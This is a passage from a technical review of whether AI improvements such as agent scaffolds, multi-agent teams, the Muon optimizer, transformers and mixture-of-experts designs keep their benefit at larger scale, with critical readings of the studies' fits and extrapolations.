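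Very weak models may not be able to use a scaffold. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) describes a comparison by Cho in which models with 2 to 3 billion parameters sometimes did worse with a minimal scaffold than with plain prompting. The gain from a scaffold can therefore rise as models become able to use it, then fall as they stop needing it, and the turning point depends on the task. A trend fitted only to models on one side of that point would predict the wrong direction of change on the other side.

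A scaffold also bundles enhancements that can work against each other. When Hu and colleagues added components to mini-SWE-agent one at a time, helper agents designed for ProgramBench raised the score by 5.9 points with the Qwen model and 4.5 with V4-Pro. Compressing the record of earlier work lowered it by 4.9 and 3.9 points, respectively, because the models lost details they needed later. A forecast for scaffolds in general would average over these differences.

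Scaffolds still help recent small models a lot on some tasks. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), many scaffolded versions of GPT-5.4-mini beat the larger GPT-5.4 without a scaffold on tests of reasoning about what other people believe or want. This result doesn't show how much GPT-5.4 would gain from a scaffold.

### A prediction registered in advance

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, predicted before collecting data that scaffolds would make less difference to more capable models. The study tested five models on 139 general-assistant questions, with three attempts at each. It compared a simple loop of reasoning and acting with two more structured scaffolds, one with separate planning, acting and reviewing roles and one that writes a plan before starting work.

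On the easier questions, the gap between the best and worst scaffold shrank as models became more capable, from 25 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 13 for Sonnet 4.6 and 3 for Opus 4.7. But this gap doesn't measure how much scaffolds help. Haiku's was wide largely because its score fell to about 23% with the scaffold that plans first.

On the harder questions, the three-role scaffold beat the simple loop by 19 points for Haiku, 22 for Sonnet and 28 for Opus, the opposite of the prediction. For the leading models of two other companies, the advantage was 6 points (Gemini 3.1 Pro) and 2 points (GPT-5.5), neither clearly different from zero. The gain therefore depended more on which company trained the model than on the model's rank within its family. This could be because some companies trained their models to plan and check their work and others did not, but the study cannot test that.

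The Claude figures leave out attempts affected by a software fault. If those attempts count as failures, Opus gains 14 points and Haiku 11, and the trend is much less clear. The simple loop also used a different web tool from the other two scaffolds, which may account for part of the gain. Starace ran every model without its long-reasoning mode, which may have hidden some absorption.

### When do several agents beat one?

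Some scaffolds run several copies of a model as cooperating agents. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) fitted a formula for when this helps. It compared a single agent with four kinds of team in 260 combinations, using nine models and six benchmarks. The teams and the single agent had the same tools, prompts and total compute budget.

The results varied widely by task. On financial analysis, a team with a coordinator raised the average score from 35% to 63%. On planning tasks in Minecraft, where each step depends on the one before, the same kind of team lowered the average score from 57% to 28%.

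The fitted formula has 20 terms. The ones that matter here describe how the number of agents interacts with the single agent's score:

effect of more agents = 0.040 − 0.236·P

P is the single agent's score, measured in standard deviations from the average. The effect falls to zero at P = 0.040/0.236, or 0.17 standard deviations above average. Kim and colleagues translate this into a score of about 45%, beyond which extra agents tend to hurt. That figure should be slightly higher, because the threshold is above average and the average single-agent score was 46.6%. The threshold is also imprecise, because the 95% interval for the 0.040 runs from −0.074 to 0.155. That alone could put the threshold anywhere from 0.31 standard deviations below average to 0.66 above.

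The evidence for the interaction itself is moderate. Its p-value is 0.004 if we treat all 260 results as independent, but 0.105 after correcting for the results coming from only six benchmarks. Kim and colleagues call the threshold their most robust finding because the term for the single agent's score remains significant after the correction. But that term shows only that teams do better on tasks where a single agent does better, not that the benefit of a team shrinks.

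Noise can also produce part of the pattern. If a single agent scores low by bad luck, a team will look like an improvement, and two of the benchmarks had only 20 tasks each. Teams also don't always help when single agents score low. Single agents averaged about 34% on a set of command-line tasks, almost the same as in finance, but the team with a coordinator scored 19% lower than a single agent in relative terms.

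The formula explained 37% of the variation in held-out results, while a version with only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents explained 36%. The full formula picked the best arrangement in 87% of held-out cases, but those cases involved the same models and benchmarks as the data used to fit it.

Kim and colleagues then tried it on three newer models, using 100 web-research tasks. Here are the predicted and actual scores:

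| | Predicted for all three | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3.0 Pro | Gemini 3.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 52% | 45% | 36% | 34% |
| Team with a coordinator | 48% | 48% | 44% | 48% |
| Team of equals | 50% | 48% | 50% | 40% |
| Coordinator plus direct contact between agents | 56% | 39% | 44% | 40% |

The predictions for the first two kinds of team were mostly close. But the formula always overestimated the single agent's score, so it predicted that these teams would do slightly worse than one agent, when they did better with all three models. It also picked the wrong arrangement as best for every model. The three models had the same general ability score, but the best team added 3 points for GPT-5.2 and 14 for each Gemini model, whose single agents were weaker. That fits the idea that teams help most where a single agent struggles, but to use this idea, a forecaster would have needed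 to measure the single agent's performance first.

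## Do better optimizers keep their advantage in larger models?

Researchers can test optimizers more cleanly than they can test prompts and scaffolds on successive model releases, because they can train the same model twice on the same text, change only the optimizer, and repeat the comparison at several sizes. But groups that did this carefully disagree about whether the newest optimizers lose their advantage as models grow.

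### From AdamW to Muon

At each training step, the computer calculates the gradient, which measures how the loss would change if each parameter increased slightly. The optimizer uses the gradient to update the parameters. The simplest optimizer, gradient descent, moves every parameter against its gradient by an amount proportional to the learning rate.

AdamW adjusts the step for each parameter separately. It keeps a running average m of the parameter's gradient and a running average v of the gradient's square, and updates the parameter w by the rule

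w ← w − η·m/(√v + ε) − η·λ·w

Here η is the learning rate and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Dividing by √v makes the steps about the same size for parameters with small gradients as for those with large ones. The last term is weight decay, which pulls every parameter slightly towards zero, and λ sets the strength of that pull.

Most parameters belong to matrices, but AdamW ignores this structure. Matrix-based optimizers treat the gradient of a whole matrix as one object. Any matrix G can be split into independent directions, each with its own strength, as G = UΣVᵀ, where Σ holds the strengths. Muon, introduced in 2024, sets all the strengths to 1 and uses UVᵀ as the update. If the gradient has a strength of 10 in one direction and 0.1 in another, gradient descent moves 100 times as far in the first direction, while Muon moves equally far in both. Muon approximates UVᵀ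 with five rounds of matrix multiplication because calculating it exactly at every step would be slow.

Shampoo, an older method, multiplies the gradient on both sides by matrices built from running averages of past gradients. Without the averaging, its update is the same as Muon's. SOAP uses Shampoo's matrices to find a better set of axes and then runs Adam along them.

An optimizer's speedup usually means how many times as much training text AdamW would need to reach the same loss with a model of the same size. This is a CEG measured at a fixed model size. It leaves out the extra time matrix-based optimizers take per step, which good implementations keep below 10%. An overhead of 10% would cancel a speedup of 1.1 but only reduce a speedup of 1.4 to 1.27.

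### A twofold gain and a weak baseline

*Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* (Liu et al., 2025) reported that Muon was about twice as efficient as AdamW. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (Qiu, Chen et al., 2025) describes this result as a consistent twofold speedup in models with 400 million to 1.5 billion parameters. *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws* (Ramani and Jain, 2026) cites a more exact figure, with Muon matching AdamW using 52% of the training compute.

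Liu and colleagues had added weight decay to Muon and rescaled its updates to match the size of AdamW's. *Towards a Principled Muon under μP* (Zhao, 2026) gives the scaling factor as 0.2·√max(m, n) for a matrix with m rows and n columns.

In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) list eight optimizers whose inventors claimed a speedup of about 2 over AdamW. Several of those inventors had used GPT-3's training recipe for a model with 100 million parameters as their baseline. Wen, Hall and colleagues got a speedup of 2 over that baseline by changing only AdamW's learning rate.

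Liu and colleagues did not use that recipe, but their comparison is open to other objections. They gave both optimizers the same learning rate and weight decay, although even similar optimizers can need very different settings. Lion, a relative of AdamW, works best with a weight decay of about 0.6, compared with 0.1 for AdamW. They also judged optimizers partly by checkpoints from the middle of training, but the loss curves of two optimizers can cross, sometimes more than once, as the learning rate falls towards the end of a run.

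### An advantage that shrinks with size

Wen and colleagues compared eleven optimizers, including AdamW, on models with 130, 300 and 520 million parameters, then tested the leading ones on models with up to 1.2 billion. All the models had 32 layers and differed only in width. The researchers trained them on 1, 2, 4 and 8 times the compute-optimal amount of text, which they took to be 20 tokens per parameter, and measured the loss on a separate collection of English web pages.

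They tuned the optimizers in three stages:

1. In six combinations of model size and text, they varied one setting at a time and kept any change that lowered the loss by more than 0.003, until no change helped.
2. In six further combinations, they tuned only the settings whose best values had shifted with model size or the amount of text.
3. For the 1.2-billion-parameter models, they fitted formulas to the best settings found so far and extrapolated.

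None of the optimizers was twice as fast as AdamW. The best matrix-based ones reached a speedup of 1.4 at 130 million parameters and about 1.3 at 300 and 520 million. At 1.2 billion, Muon and SOAP were only about 1.1 times as fast as AdamW, and no longer clearly faster than NAdamW, a small modification of AdamW that uses Nesterov momentum. When 1.2-billion-parameter models were trained on eight times the optimal amount of text, the AdamW model averaged 67.2% on ten benchmarks and the Muon model 67.0%, so Muon's lower loss brought no visible gain in benchmark scores.

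The measured losses show how small the differences are. This table gives Muon's lead over NAdamW:

| Parameters | Optimal text | 2× text | 4× text | 8× text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 130 million | 0.067 | 0.025 | 0.023 | 0.011 |
| 300 million | 0.024 | 0.017 | 0.011 | 0.007 |
| 520 million | 0.027 | 0.011 | 0.010 | 0.007 |

Most of the decline in the lead occurs between the two smallest models. The lead hardly changes between 300 and 520 million parameters. A trend fitted to all the sizes therefore depends heavily on the smallest model, which is the least relevant to a forecast for large models.

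The lead in loss also shrinks as the amount of text grows, but Wen and colleagues found that the speedups over AdamW increased for Muon, SOAP and a third matrix-based optimizer, Kron. Both can happen because extra text lowers the loss less and less, so AdamW needs more of it to close a given gap. According to their fitted law for AdamW at 1.2 billion parameters, closing a gap of 0.01 takes 11% more text at the optimal amount and 21% more at eight times that amount. Muon did best with up to four times the optimal amount, but SOAP and Kron overtook it at eight times.

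### A forecast for 7 billion parameters

Wen and colleagues also extrapolated. They fitted the two-term law in parameters and tokens separately to AdamW and Muon, using the losses of 16 runs, and the fits put Muon slightly behind at 7 billion parameters with the optimal amount of text. From their constants, the loss breaks down as follows:

| Part of the predicted loss | AdamW | Muon |
|---|---|---|
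| Due to limited model size | 0.631 | 0.479 |
| Due to limited text | 0.207 | 0.288 |
| Irreducible loss | 1.732 | 1.806 |
| Total | 2.571 | 2.573 |

The two fitted curves cross at about 5 billion parameters. But at 7 billion they differ by only 0.002, which is less than the typical error of either fit within the measured range (0.003 for AdamW and 0.005 for Muon). This small gap is also what remains after much larger differences between the terms of the two fits cancel. Muon's fitted irreducible loss is 0.074 higher than AdamW's, even though both optimizers trained on the same text. The refits by Volkova and colleagues showed that separate fits to a few runs often produce such offsetting errors, so this forecast adds little to the measured trend.

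Even within the measured range, an error of 0.005 matters. At 1.2 billion parameters and the optimal amount of text, the fitted laws give Muon a lead of 0.016, which corresponds to a speedup of about 1.19. Changing that lead by 0.005 would lower the speedup to 1.12 or raise it to 1.25.

### A second benchmark

In *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025) ran a similar comparison at about the same time, training about 2,900 models with up to 720 million parameters. Qiu and colleagues report that the speedups of matrix-based optimizers over AdamW also decreased with scale in this study.

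The best optimizers differ between the two benchmarks. In models with 720 million parameters, Semenov and colleagues got the lowest losses from AdEMAMix and MARS, which modify AdamW's running averages and do not use matrix structure. Wen and colleagues suggest that batch size, the amount of text processed in each step, explains much of the difference. Semenov and colleagues' most thoroughly tuned runs used about 20,000 or 100,000 tokens per step, while Wen and colleagues used at least 400,000. Gradients from small batches are noisy, which favors optimizers that average the noise away. But batch size can't be the whole explanation, because Qiu and colleagues later found a clear advantage for Muon with only about 120,000 tokens per step.

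The second benchmark also shows that reusing settings tuned for short runs can make an optimizer's advantage seem to fade in longer ones. Semenov and colleagues tuned their smallest models, with 124 million parameters, on 2.1 billion tokens and reused the settings for longer runs. AdamW narrowed the gap with SOAP and with D-Muon, a version of Muon that applies weight decay to all parameters, as the runs got longer. When they tuned again for 16.8 billion tokens, SOAP and D-Muon moved closer to the leader, AdEMAMix, so the reused settings caused at least part of their weakness in long runs.

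### The reply: wrong rules for larger models

Qiu and colleagues argue that the decline with model size has the same kind of cause. Tuning large models directly takes so much compute that researchers tune small ones and carry the settings over. If the rule for carrying them over suits AdamW but not Muon, Muon's loss gets worse relative to AdamW's as models grow, even if Muon's true speedup is constant.

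Their rule for the learning rate extends a method called μP (maximal update parameterization). Each output of a layer is a sum over all its inputs, so in a wider layer, equally large changes to the parameters can add up to a larger change in the output. μP chooses the learning rate so that one training step changes each layer's output by about the same amount at any width. For AdamW, this makes the learning rate inversely proportional to the number of inputs. For Muon, the rule is

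η ∝ √(d_out/d_in)

where d_in and d_out are the numbers of inputs and outputs of the matrix. When a model becomes twice as wide, d_in and d_out both double in its hidden layers. Their ratio stays the same, so Muon's learning rate does too, while AdamW's halves.

Qiu and colleagues found that, with any optimizer, weight decay should pull the weights towards zero at each step with a strength inversely proportional to the model's width. This strength is usually η·λ, the learning rate times the weight decay coefficient. AdamW's learning rate already falls in inverse proportion to width, so λ can stay constant. Muon's learning rate stays the same, so a constant λ makes the pull too strong in wider models. The models in this debate range in width from 512 to 1,536, so a λ that suits the smallest would make the pull three times too strong in the largest.

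To test the rules, they copied the widths and depths of Wen and colleagues' models, which by their count have 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They tuned every optimizer thoroughly only at the smallest size, then applied the rules at the larger sizes. Muon, SOAP and Shampoo all kept a speedup of about 1.4 over AdamW at every size. When they instead used the same learning rate and weight decay at every size, the speedups shrank quickly. When they gave Muon the rules that suit AdamW, its speedup fell below 1.1 at the largest size, about what Wen and colleagues had found.

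This is strong evidence because changing the rule makes the decline appear or disappear while the optimizers and models stay the same. The baseline, AdamW, also got its own correct rules. For all four optimizers, doubling or halving the learning rate or weight decay in the larger models never lowered the loss.

A small error in the settings is enough to hide the benefit, because a 1.4x speedup lowers the loss by only 1.7% when the scaling exponent is 0.05.

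### Does the reply settle the dispute?

Wen and colleagues fitted a separate formula for each optimizer's settings instead of reusing old ones, and the drop from 1.4 to about 1.3 occurred in models they had tuned directly. But as models grew, they adjusted the learning rate, warmup, weight decay and batch size for AdamW, while they adjusted only the learning rate for Muon because a single value of each other setting had come close enough to the best loss in every early test.

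"Close enough" meant a loss within 0.0064 of the best. At 1.2 billion parameters and the optimal amount of text, lowering the loss by that much takes about 7% more text. The tolerance alone could therefore hide some of Muon's advantage, but not the whole difference between 1.1 and 1.4. They also checked the extrapolated settings with a full search at 1.2 billion parameters, but only for AdamW. Its loss came within 0.003 of the best, but Muon's settings could have been further off.

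Qiu and colleagues' results also have limits. They measured speedups only in models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, while the other study's clearest figure, a speedup of 1.1, comes from models trained on eight times as much text. Developers often train well beyond the optimal ratio, and it remains unclear whether better optimizers keep their advantage in larger models trained that way. The μP rules are also derived for infinitely wide networks. At realistic widths, the best learning rate for Shampoo and SOAP still drifted until the researchers split the matrices into blocks of fixed size. They warn that μP may need a correction when the width grows by more than a factor of 10. Zhao adds that many ways of applying μP to Muon guarantee the right scaling only near the start of training, while methods that maintain it throughout often add a lot of computation.

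For training near 20 tokens per parameter, the reply is more convincing than the original claim that the advantage declines, but it doesn't support the twofold gain. Qiu and colleagues think the update-matching rule of Liu and colleagues is also wrong, but a wrong rule for Muon should make its advantage smaller. A poorly tuned AdamW more likely explains why Liu and colleagues found a gain of 2 instead of 1.4.

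Using the wrong rule to carry optimizer settings from small models to larger ones does the most damage at large sizes. Tuning the baseline poorly distorts the comparison most at small sizes, as Lourie and colleagues' experiments implied. Either mistake makes a constant benefit appear to shrink as models grow. To rule out both, a researcher needs to tune both optimizers well at the small sizes and check their settings again at the largest.

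### Extending the two trends

For example, one could extrapolate by drawing a straight line through the speedups of 1.4 at 130 million parameters and 1.1 at 1.2 billion on a plot of log speedup against log model size. Alternatively, one could assume that the speedup stays at 1.4, as Qiu and colleagues found up to 1.4 billion parameters.

| Parameters | Speedup on the straight line | Constant speedup |
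|---|---|---|
| 1.2 billion | 1.10 | 1.4 |
| 3 billion | 1.00 | 1.4 |
| 7 billion | 0.91 | 1.4 |
| 1 trillion | 0.53 | 1.4 |

If the straight line continues, the advantage vanishes at about 3 billion parameters, and at a trillion AdamW would need only about half as much text as Muon. This forecast is unreliable, because rounding alone makes the size at which the advantage vanishes very uncertain. If the speedup measured as 1.1 was really 1.05, the advantage vanishes below 2 billion parameters, and if it was 1.15, at nearly 6 billion. The shape of the curve is also a guess. The same two points fit a curve on which the part of the speedup above 1 shrinks as a power of model size. That curve gives a speedup of 1.03 at 7 billion parameters and never falls to 1.

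According to the fitted law for AdamW, a 1.4-fold compute saving at 7 billion parameters would lower the loss by about 0.026, whereas the separate fits predict that Muon's loss would be 0.002 higher than AdamW's. Fitting errors are typically 0.003 to 0.005, so training one well-tuned model with each optimizer could distinguish these predictions. This direct test is feasible, since each model would take about 6 × 10^21 FLOP to train, roughly a fiftieth of the compute for GPT-3.

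Muon's use in much larger models does not provide this test. The Chinese company Moonshot AI trained the trillion-parameter Kimi K2 with a Muon variant called MuonClip. The run showed that Muon can work at that scale, and it makes a large disadvantage like the one in the bottom row of the table hard to believe. But measuring the speedup would require training a second trillion-parameter model with a well-tuned AdamW. Developers may also prefer Muon for reasons other than speed. It saves memory by keeping one running average for each matrix parameter instead of AdamW's two, and Qiu and colleagues found it the easiest of the matrix-based optimizers to tune.

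### Does an optimizer change the exponent?

If an optimizer's speedup over another stays at 1.4 as models grow, the scaling laws for the two optimizers have equal exponents, as in the shared law of Volkova and colleagues. Two theoretical studies from 2026 reach opposite conclusions about whether the choice of optimizer changes the exponent.

Ramani and Jain studied a simplified network in which only the last layer is trained and all other connections stay fixed at random values. Training this layer is a linear regression, so they could represent each optimizer as a matrix that multiplies the gradient. They varied the number of random features from 25 to 5,000 and fitted a power law to the loss at the five largest sizes.

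Their results depend on how unevenly the variation in the data is spread across directions. With a spread they consider typical of language, the exponent was 0.12 for gradient descent, 0.16 for the stand-in for AdamW and 0.31 for the stand-in for Muon. With a more even spread, the stand-ins for AdamW and Muon had exponents of 0.30 and 0.35. In their explanation, gradient descent first learns the directions in which the data vary most and does not finish learning the others. An optimizer that equalizes the directions learns more of the weak ones, and a larger network has more of these to learn.

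If exponents of 0.16 and 0.31 carried over to real language models, the ratio between the model size AdamW needs to match Muon and the size of the Muon model would grow nearly eightfold each time the Muon model grew tenfold. Neither side of the dispute over transformers has observed an effect close to that size. Ramani and Jain do not treat their model as a calibrated forecast, and they suggest that the effect may weaken in networks that learn their own features.

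The training procedure may also exaggerate the difference. Every iterative optimizer ran for 2,000 steps regardless of network size, and most used a learning rate from a formula instead of a search. Gradient descent's exponent may therefore be small partly because training was unfinished.

In *Optimizer-Dependent Training Dynamics Converge to the Same One-Third Optimal Data Scaling*, Lee, Basil and colleagues (2026) trained a single layer to reproduce the choices of a fixed "teacher" layer, using seven optimizers that included gradient descent, Adam and Muon. They kept the layer's size fixed, tuned the learning rate separately for each amount of data, and measured how loss fell with more data.

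They split the loss into two parts. One comes from weights that are still too small, which makes the predictions underconfident, and the other from weights that point in slightly the wrong direction. During training, each part falls as a power of the number of steps, with exponents α_r for size and α_t for direction. Both exponents are close to 1/3 for gradient descent. Adam increases the weights faster but corrects their direction more slowly, with exponents of 0.48 and 0.08.

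In all seven optimizers, the exponents approximately obeyed the relation

2α_r + α_t = 1

The theory gives (2α_r + α_t)/3 as the exponent for the best loss reachable with a given amount of data, so an optimizer that satisfies 2α_r + α_t = 1 has an exponent of 1/3. When Lee and colleagues measured this exponent directly, six of the seven optimizers came within 2.5% of 1/3. The seventh, which uses just the sign of each gradient, reached 1/3 only when they also chose the best batch size. In this model, a better optimizer lowers the loss by a constant factor but does not make it fall faster with more data.

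The result depends on tuning. The best learning rate for gradient descent hardly changed with the amount of data, while Adam's fell roughly as the amount of data to the power −0.25. A researcher who tuned Adam once and then trained on 100 times as much data would use a learning rate about three times too high. The loss would then fall more slowly than it should, making Adam's exponent look worse than it is. Qiu and colleagues had found the same kind of error when they widened real transformers.

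The two theoretical studies could both be right, since one varies network size and the other the amount of data, and an optimizer could change only the exponent for size. But Volkova and colleagues fitted nearly unchanged parameter efficiencies, which give little support to the large effect of size in the random network. The single-layer model is also very different from a language model, with no hidden layers or weight decay. Still, its equal exponents agree with the best-controlled measurements in transformers, so a constant speedup is the better starting assumption for Muon at around 20 tokens per parameter.

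## Which changes to architecture and data pay off more at larger scale?

A better optimizer seems to save about the same share of compute at every model size tested so far. In contrast, replacing an older type of network with the transformer saved a larger share as models grew, and strict data filtering helped short training runs but hurt long ones.

### From LSTMs to transformers

Before 2017, most strong language models were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks). An LSTM processes one token at a time and stores its memory of the text so far in a fixed number of values. A transformer can access the earlier tokens directly.

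In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (revised 2026), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues compared transformers of about 1.6 to 29 million parameters with LSTMs of up to 20.5 million, training both on 40 tokens per parameter. They also trained a "retro" transformer that reversed four refinements made since 2017, to the activation function, the way the model encodes word positions, the type and placement of normalization, and the learning-rate schedule.

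The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach a loss of 4.4. The fitted exponents are 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the transformer, so the transformer's CEG grows about 2.4-fold for each tenfold increase in its compute.

The retro transformer had an exponent of 0.089, a difference of only 0.004, so the four refinements together gave a nearly constant gain. If that difference is real, their CEG still grows by about 11% for each tenfold rise in compute, which is too little to notice in models this small.

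The figure of 29 depends on a short extrapolation. The largest LSTM used roughly 10^17 FLOP by the usual estimate, but the fitted LSTM curve doesn't reach a loss of 4.4 until nearly 10^18 FLOP.

The LSTMs may also have been weaker than necessary. Gundlach and colleagues dropped a form of regularization that made the LSTMs worse, and checked that two layers did no better than one. But the training signal in the LSTMs reached back only 32 tokens, while the transformers could use up to 128. The researchers found very little earlier work on scaling LSTMs, and they acknowledge that tuning the hyperparameters thoroughly at every size might narrow the gap. If poor hyperparameters hurt the larger LSTMs most, they explain part of the difference in exponents.

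### Gains that do not multiply

Developers usually adopt several enhancements at once, and their combined gain can be smaller than the product of their separate CEGs. Gundlach and colleagues undid refinements one at a time in a transformer with 3.6 million parameters. They measured a gain of 1.44 times from the newer position encoding, 1.17 times from the newer activation function, and 1.87 times from normalizing before each processing step instead of after it. Multiplying the separate gains of all the refinements gives 3.55, but the fitted curves for the modern and retro transformers differ by a factor of only 1.33.

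The same thing happens over the whole path from the LSTM to the modern transformer. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, but the measured gain is 7.9. The step from the LSTM to the retro transformer contributes the same factor to both numbers, so the entire discrepancy comes from the four later refinements.

Gundlach and colleagues suggest that the parts of a modern recipe suit each other, so an old part does more harm in a new model than it did in its original setting.

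The size of this overestimate depends on how the gains are measured. Comparing individual training curves instead of fitted ones gives the four refinements a combined gain of a factor of 2.7. Multiplying their separate gains then overestimates the combined gain by about a third, rather than by a factor of nearly three. Either way, a forecaster who wants to predict the benefit of a package should train models with the whole package.

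### Across five orders of magnitude

Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which they take as typical of notable models in 2023. The shares below use logarithms, so that factors add up:

| Change | Gain at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP | Share of the log gain |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers that follow Kaplan's advice on dividing compute | 352 | 72% |
| Dividing compute as Hoffmann and colleagues advise | 3.7 | 16% |
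| All changes assumed to have a constant gain | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360 | 100% |

The two changes whose benefit depends on scale account for 88% of the logarithm of the total gain. At 10^16 FLOP, the total gain might be only about 20-fold. *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimated a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, so a factor of 6.5 remains unexplained.

The largest runs used about 1 to 2 × 10^17 FLOP, so the forecast extrapolates by roughly five orders of magnitude. The constants reproduce the published gain only if the gain counts the compute that an LSTM would have to add, which requires extending the LSTM curve to about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, eight orders of magnitude beyond the largest LSTM. If the gain instead counts the compute that an LSTM developer with 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP would save, the factor for the first two rows together is about 230 instead of about 1,300.

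The estimated total gain depends heavily on the exponents. In a sensitivity analysis, Gundlach and colleagues made the difference between the LSTM and transformer exponents 25% smaller or larger while keeping the loss at 10^16 FLOP at its measured value, and the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. When they kept the coefficient fixed instead, it ranged from 17 to 2.16 million, but this exaggerates the uncertainty because it also changes the losses in the range where they had data.

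The statistical error on each exponent is 0.001 or less. Tuning and the choice of text could cause larger errors, which the error bars don't include. The two scale-dependent changes still accounted for more than half of the log gain throughout the 25% test. The evidence that these two changes are important is therefore much stronger than the evidence for the figure of 3,360.

### Progress compared with what?

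If a benefit grows with scale, the rate of progress depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of transformers that grow at the historical rate and use mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the network runs for each token. The CEG of these models rises by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but stays at 2 when measured against "dense" transformers, in which every parameter runs for every token.

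Both rates describe the same models. A developer who already uses transformers gets none of the 63%. A forecast that a benefit will grow with scale is therefore useful only if the baseline is something people would otherwise build.

However, the rate of zero follows from an assumption. Gundlach and colleagues trained no mixture-of-experts models and took the constant factor of 2 from earlier papers. Forethought objects that later studies found a larger gain that grows with compute, so the paper probably understates how much progress depends on scale.

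### Mixture of experts: a forecast that reversed

A mixture-of-experts model replaces some layers with many parallel "experts", and a small router sends each token to one or a few of them. Adding experts increases the total number of parameters but hardly changes the compute or the number of parameters active for each token.

Clark, de las Casas and colleagues (2022), in *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models*, fitted a law to 168 models with up to 512 experts and three kinds of router. Leaving out a correction for very small and very large numbers of experts, it is

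log L = a·log N + b·log E + c·log N·log E + d

N is the number of active parameters, and E here is the number of experts, not the irreducible loss. For the best router, b was −0.108 and c was 0.009. The loss therefore falls as a power of the number of experts, with an exponent of

b + c·log₁₀N

This exponent is −0.045 for a model with 10 million active parameters and −0.027 for one with a billion. It reaches zero at about a trillion, and experts no longer help models larger than that. Clark and colleagues put the limit at 937 billion active parameters for the best router, and at 85 and 83 billion for the other two.

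Such a limit is very sensitive to c. Raising c from 0.009 to 0.010 would move it from a trillion to about 63 billion.

The more serious problem is that Clark and colleagues trained every model on 130 billion tokens, whatever its size. That is plenty for a model with a billion active parameters, but a model at the predicted limit would get only about 0.14 tokens per parameter, when the optimum for a dense model is about 20. They warned that their figures held only for 130 billion tokens and expected the limit to rise with more text.

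Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*, dropped this assumption. They ran over 100 experiments with between 16 and 130 billion tokens. They also varied the size of the experts, which earlier work had usually kept the same as the layer they replaced. Their law is

L = c + (g/G^γ + a)/N^α + b/D^β

Here N is the total number of parameters, D is the number of tokens, and c is the irreducible loss. G is the granularity, or how many smaller experts replace each full-size one. If compute is split optimally between parameters and tokens for both kinds of model, the law predicts that a mixture-of-experts model trained with 10^20 FLOP matches a dense model trained with 20 times as much compute. Beyond 10^25 FLOP, the factor exceeds 40, so the predicted benefit grows with scale, contrary to the earlier expectation that it would disappear.

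Krajewski and colleagues attribute the earlier forecast to the fixed amount of text. They say that dense models win once a model has grown far too large for its text, but their own fitted constants do not reproduce this result. At 130 billion tokens, limited text adds 0.72 to the loss of mixture-of-experts models and 1.04 to that of dense ones. This difference outweighs anything that dense models gain from the size term, so the law predicts a lower loss for mixture-of-experts models at every size, even if the amount of text never increases.

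Most of the constants were fitted separately for the two kinds of model, which can easily lead to attributing a benefit to the wrong term. The fixed amount of training text is still the most plausible reason the benefit fades, because extra parameters don't help much when a model has too little text.

The factor of 40 is also uncertain. The study's largest runs used less than about 10^20 FLOP, and its fitted irreducible loss of 0.47 is far below the 1.7 to 2.0 that most other studies found. Leaving out the best 20% of models hardly changed the law's constants, but that test extrapolates much less far than the forecast does.

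### Later evidence on experts

*Towards Greater Leverage* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2025) fits a scaling law directly to the benefit of using a mixture-of-experts model. It calls this benefit "efficiency leverage", meaning the model's CEG compared with a dense model. The team, from the Chinese company Ant Group, trained over 300 models. For each kind of architecture, they increased both model size and the amount of training text as compute grew. They used separate scaling laws for dense and mixture-of-experts models to set the learning rate and batch size.

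The leverage grew with compute in every architecture they tested. It also grew as the share of experts active for each token fell. The formula, fitted to cases with a leverage below 6, predicted the higher ones well. This tests the gap between two curves on held-out cases, which most studies of enhancements don't do.

The formula predicted a leverage of more than 7 at 10^22 FLOP, over 30 times the compute of the largest runs in the main experiments. To check this, Tian and colleagues trained a mixture-of-experts model with 0.85 billion active parameters out of 17.5 billion, and a dense model with 6.1 billion, both on a trillion tokens. The mixture-of-experts model reached a slightly lower loss with less than a seventh of the compute. The test covered only one pair of models, but the prediction was made before they were trained.

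Both groups find that leverage grows with compute, but their estimates of its size differ widely. With one parameter in 64 active, roughly as in the models of Krajewski and colleagues, the formula of Tian and colleagues gives a leverage of about 5.5 at 10^20 FLOP, compared with the 20 that Krajewski and colleagues report. The growth rates are closer. For each tenfold rise in compute, leverage grows by about 26% using Tian and colleagues' constants at the settings they recommend, and by about 15% using Krajewski and colleagues' rise from 20 to 40 over five orders of magnitude.

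Krajewski and colleagues recommend smaller experts as compute grows, but Tian and colleagues find that the best expert size hardly changes with compute. Part of this disagreement may come from the router, since uneven routing made small experts less useful.

Mixture of experts has since become a dominant design for large language models, according to Tian and colleagues. This fits the revised forecasts but doesn't test the original limit, because even a model with a trillion total parameters activates only a small part of them for each token.

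If the leverage at 10^22 FLOP is 7 instead of 2, the total gain of 3,360 in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* becomes about 12,000, assuming the gains multiply. Progress measured against dense transformers would then be about 15% a year instead of zero, if the leverage grows 26% with each tenfold rise in compute.

### When does filtering data stop helping?

Better data may matter as much as better architecture. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, compared model recipes from GPT-2 to OLMo 2 with text collections from the same years. On what they call a naive reading of their result, better data accounts for most of the progress between 2019 and 2024. Epoch AI also thinks much of what people call algorithmic progress may come from better data.

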